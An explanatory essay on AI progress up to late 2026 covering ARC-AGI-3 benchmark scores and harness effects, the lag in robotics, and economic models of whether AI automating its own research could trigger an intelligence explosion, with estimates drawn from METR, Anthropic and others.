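Test designers can also leave out the instructions to see whether a system finds a goal by itself. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple visual games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can take actions, but nobody explains the rules or says how to win. To win, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan a way to get there.

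Scores depend on how efficiently a system plays as well as on whether it finishes. *Schema* (2026), which presents a system for discovering how unfamiliar environments work, gives the formula. Later levels have more weight, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. For each completed level, the player earns:

credit = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The credit can't exceed 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that gives up after two of three levels gets at most half the marks for that game:

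(1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3) = 50 per cent

The table shows scores that the ARC Prize Foundation verified on games it does not publish. The last column shows how many actions, relative to a person, the system would have taken to get each score if it had finished every level.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Actions, if it finished every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 14 times a person's |
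| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1.8 times |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3 times |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% | about the same |

A very low score probably means that a system got stuck early, and a middling score could mean either slow play or unfinished levels. Either way, the best system went from almost complete failure to roughly human efficiency in six months. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the model "a meaningful step change" in handling unfamiliar environments.

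One doubt is whether the games test intelligence. Liew (2026) reported in *Explore Before You Solve* that unintelligent strategies worked on all 25 public games. A single blind move was enough in ten of them, and repeating one action was enough in eight others. He concluded that only the private games are a real test of intelligence. This matters most for academic work such as *Schema*, which relies on the public games. The scores in the table come from games the foundation withholds, but a similar audit of those games would make the scores more convincing.

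The two September scores come from the same model on the same day and differ because of the harness. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game can fill that space with old moves. The standard harness treats every company's model alike and handles this limit poorly. The other handles it better, using features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in that space as the record of the game grows.

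This is direct evidence for the architecture camp because it shows that a change outside the model can matter a great deal. Memory is part of a system's design even when it is not part of the neural network. The size of the improvement is less clear. If Astra finished every level under both harnesses, it used only about a fifth fewer actions with the better one, and the squared formula made the difference look larger.

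Astra scored far above Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 even under the standard harness, so the gap does not show that a good harness can replace a capable model. Testing the older models with equally good memory software would show how much of Astra's perfect score came from the model and how much from the software. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models. But a test of whether a machine can find and pursue a goal should include the whole system, since people also use their memory when they play.

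### Robots

Machines remain much worse at physical work. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but they do only one task, on roads that engineers have mapped. A general-purpose robot would have to cook or clean in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, came closer to this in 2025 with a model called π0.5. Its robots wiped up spills, put dishes in the sink and made beds in homes that were not in the training data. The robots still made frequent mistakes, and the company chose which kinds of chores they did. The same year, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and promised deliveries in 2026. A 1X employee can control NEO remotely for chores it has not learned.

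When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot NEO in October 2025, it took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. A person was operating it remotely, so the slowness came from the robot's body and the remote link rather than from a lack of intelligence. Better software or faster chips alone would not have fixed the slowness.

This lag supports Moravec's paradox, since reasoning has again proved easier to automate than movement. But it contradicts the order he forecast, in which robots would match lizards first, then mice around 2020 and monkeys around 2030, and would reason like people only around 2040. AI systems were proving new theorems before any robot could be trusted to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, so reasoning did not require a machine that could see and move like an animal.

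The lag also counts against his claim that computing power sets the pace. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025 for about $3,500, is rated at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is 20 times Moravec's figure for the whole human brain, although the rating assumes very low-precision numbers. Moravec could answer that a robot has to react many times a second, and that the largest models are too slow for this and too big for its memory. Compute may therefore still limit robots even though Jetson Thor meets his requirement.

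Data are probably a tighter limit. Language models began with trillions of already published words, and nobody had collected a comparable amount of data on movement. Physical Intelligence used about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing household tasks, equivalent to ten weeks of full-time work, along with other robots' recordings and material from the web. Lenat and Feigenbaum had excluded perception and movement from their principle, but a shortage of specific experience seems to hold machines back there too. The robots' lag therefore supports Moravec's critics more than it supports him, although his explanation of why movement is hard remains a good one.

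### Scale, reinforcement learning or the harness

The improvement in goal-directed action has at least three possible causes. Developers trained larger models on more text, used far more reinforcement learning, and built better harnesses. These changes happened together, so a graph of scores over time cannot separate their effects.

Larger training runs explain only part of the rise. METR measured a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 60 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but GPT-5 took less than ten times as much compute to train, according to critics of Cotra's forecast. A small increase in compute might greatly improve performance on long tasks by making each step a little more reliable, but earlier models had received larger increases without a similar jump.

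Reinforcement learning is a better candidate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that spends 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50 per cent. After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If the post is right, forecasters who extend the recent trend are extrapolating from a one-time increase.

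The results fit this explanation. Models have improved most at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward success. They remain weaker at choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out who was right. If the gains came only from training on more text, there would be less reason to expect such a sharp division, although judgement may simply be harder for both people and machines.

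Harnesses seem to amplify an ability the model must already have. METR left GPT-3.5 and older models out of its 2026 estimates partly because its tool-using software would have needed significant changes to work with them. A web browser is of little use to a model that cannot decide what to click. Once a model can, better memory and tools may quickly improve its performance, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

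METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Compute therefore did not produce the acceleration, though it may still have produced much of the ordinary improvement.

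Reinforcement learning uses compute, so the compute camp can fairly claim much of its success, but the people who invented the training methods and built the practice environments share the credit. A laboratory could measure the contributions by training several models that differ only in the compute used on text, giving each one several amounts of reinforcement learning practice, and running every version in an old and a new harness. The tests should include work that human judges have to assess. Forecasts based on scale alone would have a sound basis if compute used on text raised the horizon by the same factor with every harness and amount of practice, but not if it helped only the versions with the most practice.

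### The critics' predictions

LeCun's argument that small errors must ruin long answers has failed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributed much of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. His claim about the physical world has held up better, since robots still cannot do unfamiliar housework reliably. But that claim has weakened too, because the robot model π0.5 started from a model trained on text and images and did not plan with a separate world model of the kind LeCun proposes.

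Marcus was right about reliability in ordinary work, at least up to October 2026. His claim that language models do not keep track of a situation is harder to defend after the results on ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and act on it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard harness, already about 125 times the best score in March. Marcus could argue that OpenAI's context management supplied some of the missing structure, but that would not explain this score. His bet with Brundage remains open until the end of 2027, and writing bug-free code from an ordinary description looks much closer to being achieved than a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

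Sutton said that predicting the next word gives a system no real goal. Whether or not that describes training accurately, systems that began with word prediction can now work out the aim of a game nobody has explained to them and then achieve it. They were also trained with reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped to found, so he deserves part of the credit.

His other prediction has held up better. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 learns during a game by keeping a record of what happened, but its parameters don't change, and it starts the next game without that record unless the harness saves it. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. People in most jobs become far more useful after several months, as they learn which colleague to ask, which old program breaks and which instructions to ignore. Better notes might give a model enough of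 this experience, or it might need to keep changing its parameters, as Sutton thinks.

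## Whether faster machines would speed up research

An AI that did every job as well as a person would be human-level. Many forecasters expect speed to lead from there to superhuman AI. Better hardware would make a human-level AI think faster, and its owners could run many copies of it. If the copies did AI research, they might design a superhuman successor much sooner than people could.

### A faster mind and a better one

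In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for one that surpasses ours in some deeper way. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours, but the dog presumably still would not gain any human insight.

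The example shows that running a mind faster does not give it abilities it lacks. It is less convincing about human-level minds because people, unlike dogs, can study how minds work and build better machines. A fast human-level AI might therefore become a better one through research. Moravec relied on this step in 1976, but it holds only if faster thinking speeds up research.

### Waiting for experiments

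Lenat and Feigenbaum doubted that faster machines would speed up research in most difficult fields. They wrote that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second. Each experiment takes months or years, only a moderate number of experiments look promising at any time, and researchers need the results before they can choose the next ones.

Suppose that each round of research takes a year, with three months of thinking and nine months of experiments. The gain from faster thinking is:

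speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that stays slow + share that gets faster ÷ its own speed-up)

If thinking takes up three months of a twelve-month round of research, and researchers think a thousand times faster while the rest of the work takes as long as before, the round speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.33. It still takes about nine months. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

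*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) replies to this kind of objection that a fixed lag of a few years between extra AI research and the resulting technology delays rapid progress but does not cancel it. That is right about a delay that happens once, such as the time it takes to build a laboratory. But in the cancer example the delay recurs in every round, so it limits the speed of progress for as long as each round depends on the last.

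Faster machines would help AI research more than medical research, because most AI experiments are computations. A chip that runs twice as fast can halve both the time an AI spends thinking and the time its test runs take, but it cannot make tumours grow faster in a medical study. The effect on AI research is harder to judge if companies get many more AI researchers through better software while their stock of chips stays the same, because those researchers would have to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Writers on the subject call the resulting runaway progress, if it happens, a software intelligence explosion.

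### Ten researchers or a thousand

In his 1998 debate with Hanson, Moravec tried to work out how far computing power could replace researchers. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation with full support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation ran at 100 MIPS in the first year, and its power doubled every year at the same price. Full AI would need 100 million MIPS, his figure for the whole brain, which was about 20 doublings away.

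He then imagined firing researchers and giving their computing budget to the rest. The last column shows how much faster each remaining researcher would have to make discoveries for the group to finish the same work by the earlier date.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year of full AI | Discoveries per researcher per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 1× |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 2.1× |
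| 125 | 8× | 17 | 9.4× |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 143× |

All four plans spend $100 million a year on computers, so they buy the same total computing power. The earlier dates come only from concentrating that power in fewer machines. Moravec did not spend the money saved on salaries, but spending it on computers would bring the dates forward by no more than about a year.

Moravec did not believe ten people could manage it. He thought many contributions depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." The scenarios therefore support keeping a large workforce, but they do not show how large, because they do not relate the number of discoveries to the number of people.

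Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model, and that Moravec still had to say how many trials the work needed, what each cost, and how the number of trials varied with the number of researchers. Hanson thought it would be better to have a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantity of each input. Here the output would be the rate of successful trials, and the inputs would be the speed of the machines and the number of researchers.

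He added that if extra researchers never hindered one another, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The cancer example shows the flaw in that plan, since the millions could not start the second round of experiments until the first had finished.

### A production function for research

Economists often use a form with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is:

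R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

R is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether done by people or AI systems. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ. When σ is 0, extra labour doesn't increase output without extra compute. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of extra compute.

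At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula turns into R = √(K × L). If labour rises a thousandfold and compute stays fixed, output rises by √1,000, or about 32-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is:

R = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2

The same thousandfold increase in labour therefore gives very different results:

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
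|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 32× | none |
| 2.58 | 330× | none |

The equal weights matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models research in general with an elasticity of 1 and puts a weight of 0.7 on thinking, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research and development spending. A thousandfold increase in thinking then multiplies research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126. But labour's share of spending in ordinary laboratories may be a poor guide to AI companies, which spend much more on computers.

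### Estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, this suggests that one can easily replace the other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

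They then accounted for the growth of AI models. A company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to find out what works, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity below 0 is impossible, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Depending on the method, a thousand times the research labour would speed up progress about 330-fold or not at all.

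In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity above 1 makes an intelligence explosion plausible. Below 1, the shortage of compute limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion. They considered this condition fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledged that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since it dropped from above the crucial value of 1 to 0.89 when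 they adjusted the cost of compute.

Davidson had already answered an earlier version of the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In that version, Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Under the formula above, this value would limit AI research to about five times its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

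Davidson found a limit below ten implausible, because such researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and improve every part of the software. The manufacturing figures come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so nobody has tested the formula over the far wider range an intelligence explosion would involve. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster.

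He also answered the argument about large experiments. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments of that size were possible, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near 0, because at that value extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It does not rule out 0.7 or 0.8, since the companies were hiring quickly during those years.

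Davidson thought the elasticity most likely lay between about 0.83 and 1. The table shows that a thousand times the labour would speed up research 10-fold at the lower value and 32-fold at the upper. The lower value also limits how far extra labour can speed up research, but the upper value does not. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. His doubts about the manufacturing estimates are convincing, but his own range for the elasticity comes from reasoning and conversations with researchers, not from measurements of AI research.

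### Tasks that only people can do

The formula treats an hour of AI labour as equal to an hour of human labour. In practice, AI may do some research tasks very quickly and be unable to do others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which research requires many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In the model, better AI technology produces more research from each unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

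These effects correspond roughly to Vinge's faster and better minds. Amdahl's law implies that once AI is fast, enabling it to do more kinds of work speeds up research much more than making it faster still. Suppose that AI does 90 per cent of the work at 100 times human speed and people do the rest. Research then goes about 9.2 times as fast as before. Doubling the AI's speed raises this only to 9.6, but halving the human share raises it to 16.8.

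Software has a similar limit if AI can improve only some of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an example in which two necessary processes each use half the total compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving until somebody improves the other.

The slow part might be the main training run on text. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that agents find this run relatively hard to improve because learning whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and money. By contrast, they can test new prompts and harnesses cheaply. Expensive training runs play the same role here as clinical experiments do in the cancer example.

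### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in 2026 to find out when AI research would keep accelerating without more people or chips. As in Davidson's 2023 model, better AI speeds up the research that improves it, but good ideas also become harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself only if:

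return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors estimated the terms using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year, and the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

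Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

For each point to raise productivity by 15 per cent, the same 16 points together would have had to raise it more than ninefold. The economists concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was probably getting stronger.

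Outsiders doubt the fourfold figure. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a low-confidence guess that AI sped up the staff's work about 1.55-fold. That comes to roughly 3 per cent a point, much further below the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But research inputs may also have grown faster than the economists assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

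The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether an explosion has begun. Whitfill and Cunningham said much the same in a note for METR (2026), calling their calibration "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce superhuman AI. The economists distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from broader abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. A system could become extremely good at making training cheaper but improve much less at work that needs judgement or experience of the world. Gaining the broader abilities would then need data that faster algorithms do not supply.

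### Evidence from inside the companies

The best place to look for an acceleration in AI research is inside the companies that would cause it. But *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that evidence on the automation of this research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by those companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed regular public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, meaning that it did large parts of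 a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

These figures show who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26 per cent that Claude led had taken no human time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times. Faster work on the rest would increase this, but time spent on supervision would reduce it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company called this an example of Amdahl's law.

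Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development. It offers internal evidence instead, including an eightfold rise in the amount of code each engineer adds to the company's shared software. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, since models may write longer programs than people would.

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
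|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8× from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Anthropic staff's productivity | about 4× | Staff survey, self-reported |
| Technical workers' productivity | 1.4× to 2× | METR survey, self-reported |
| Speed of Anthropic staff's work | about 1.55× | Guess by the Redwood Research author |
| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve | about 1.9× since October 2025 | METR's investigation |

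People can also misjudge their own productivity. In a trial with the tools of early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys.

METR's figure of 1.9 is the most relevant because it concerns the models themselves and comes from outside the company. This near doubling is far below what an eightfold rise in code might suggest. The figure also does not show how much of the acceleration AI caused, since more researchers, more compute for experiments and more reinforcement learning could all have contributed.

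Forecasters disagree about how likely larger effects are. In a 2025 METR study, the typical expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave an 8 per cent chance. Forethought put the chance of more than three years of progress being made in less than one year at about 60 per cent, but only if AI first automates its own research and a software intelligence explosion follows. Anthropic's figures do not contradict either forecast, because the company has not reached that stage.

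AI companies could find out much more by experimenting on their own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. One team might get ten times as many AI researchers, another ten times the compute, a third both and a fourth neither. The company would then compare how much training compute each team's discoveries saved at full scale. If the team with only extra AI researchers did nearly as well as the team with both, compute would be a weak bottleneck, at least over a tenfold range. If that team did hardly better than the team with neither, a thousand times as many AI researchers would probably spend most of their time waiting for compute.
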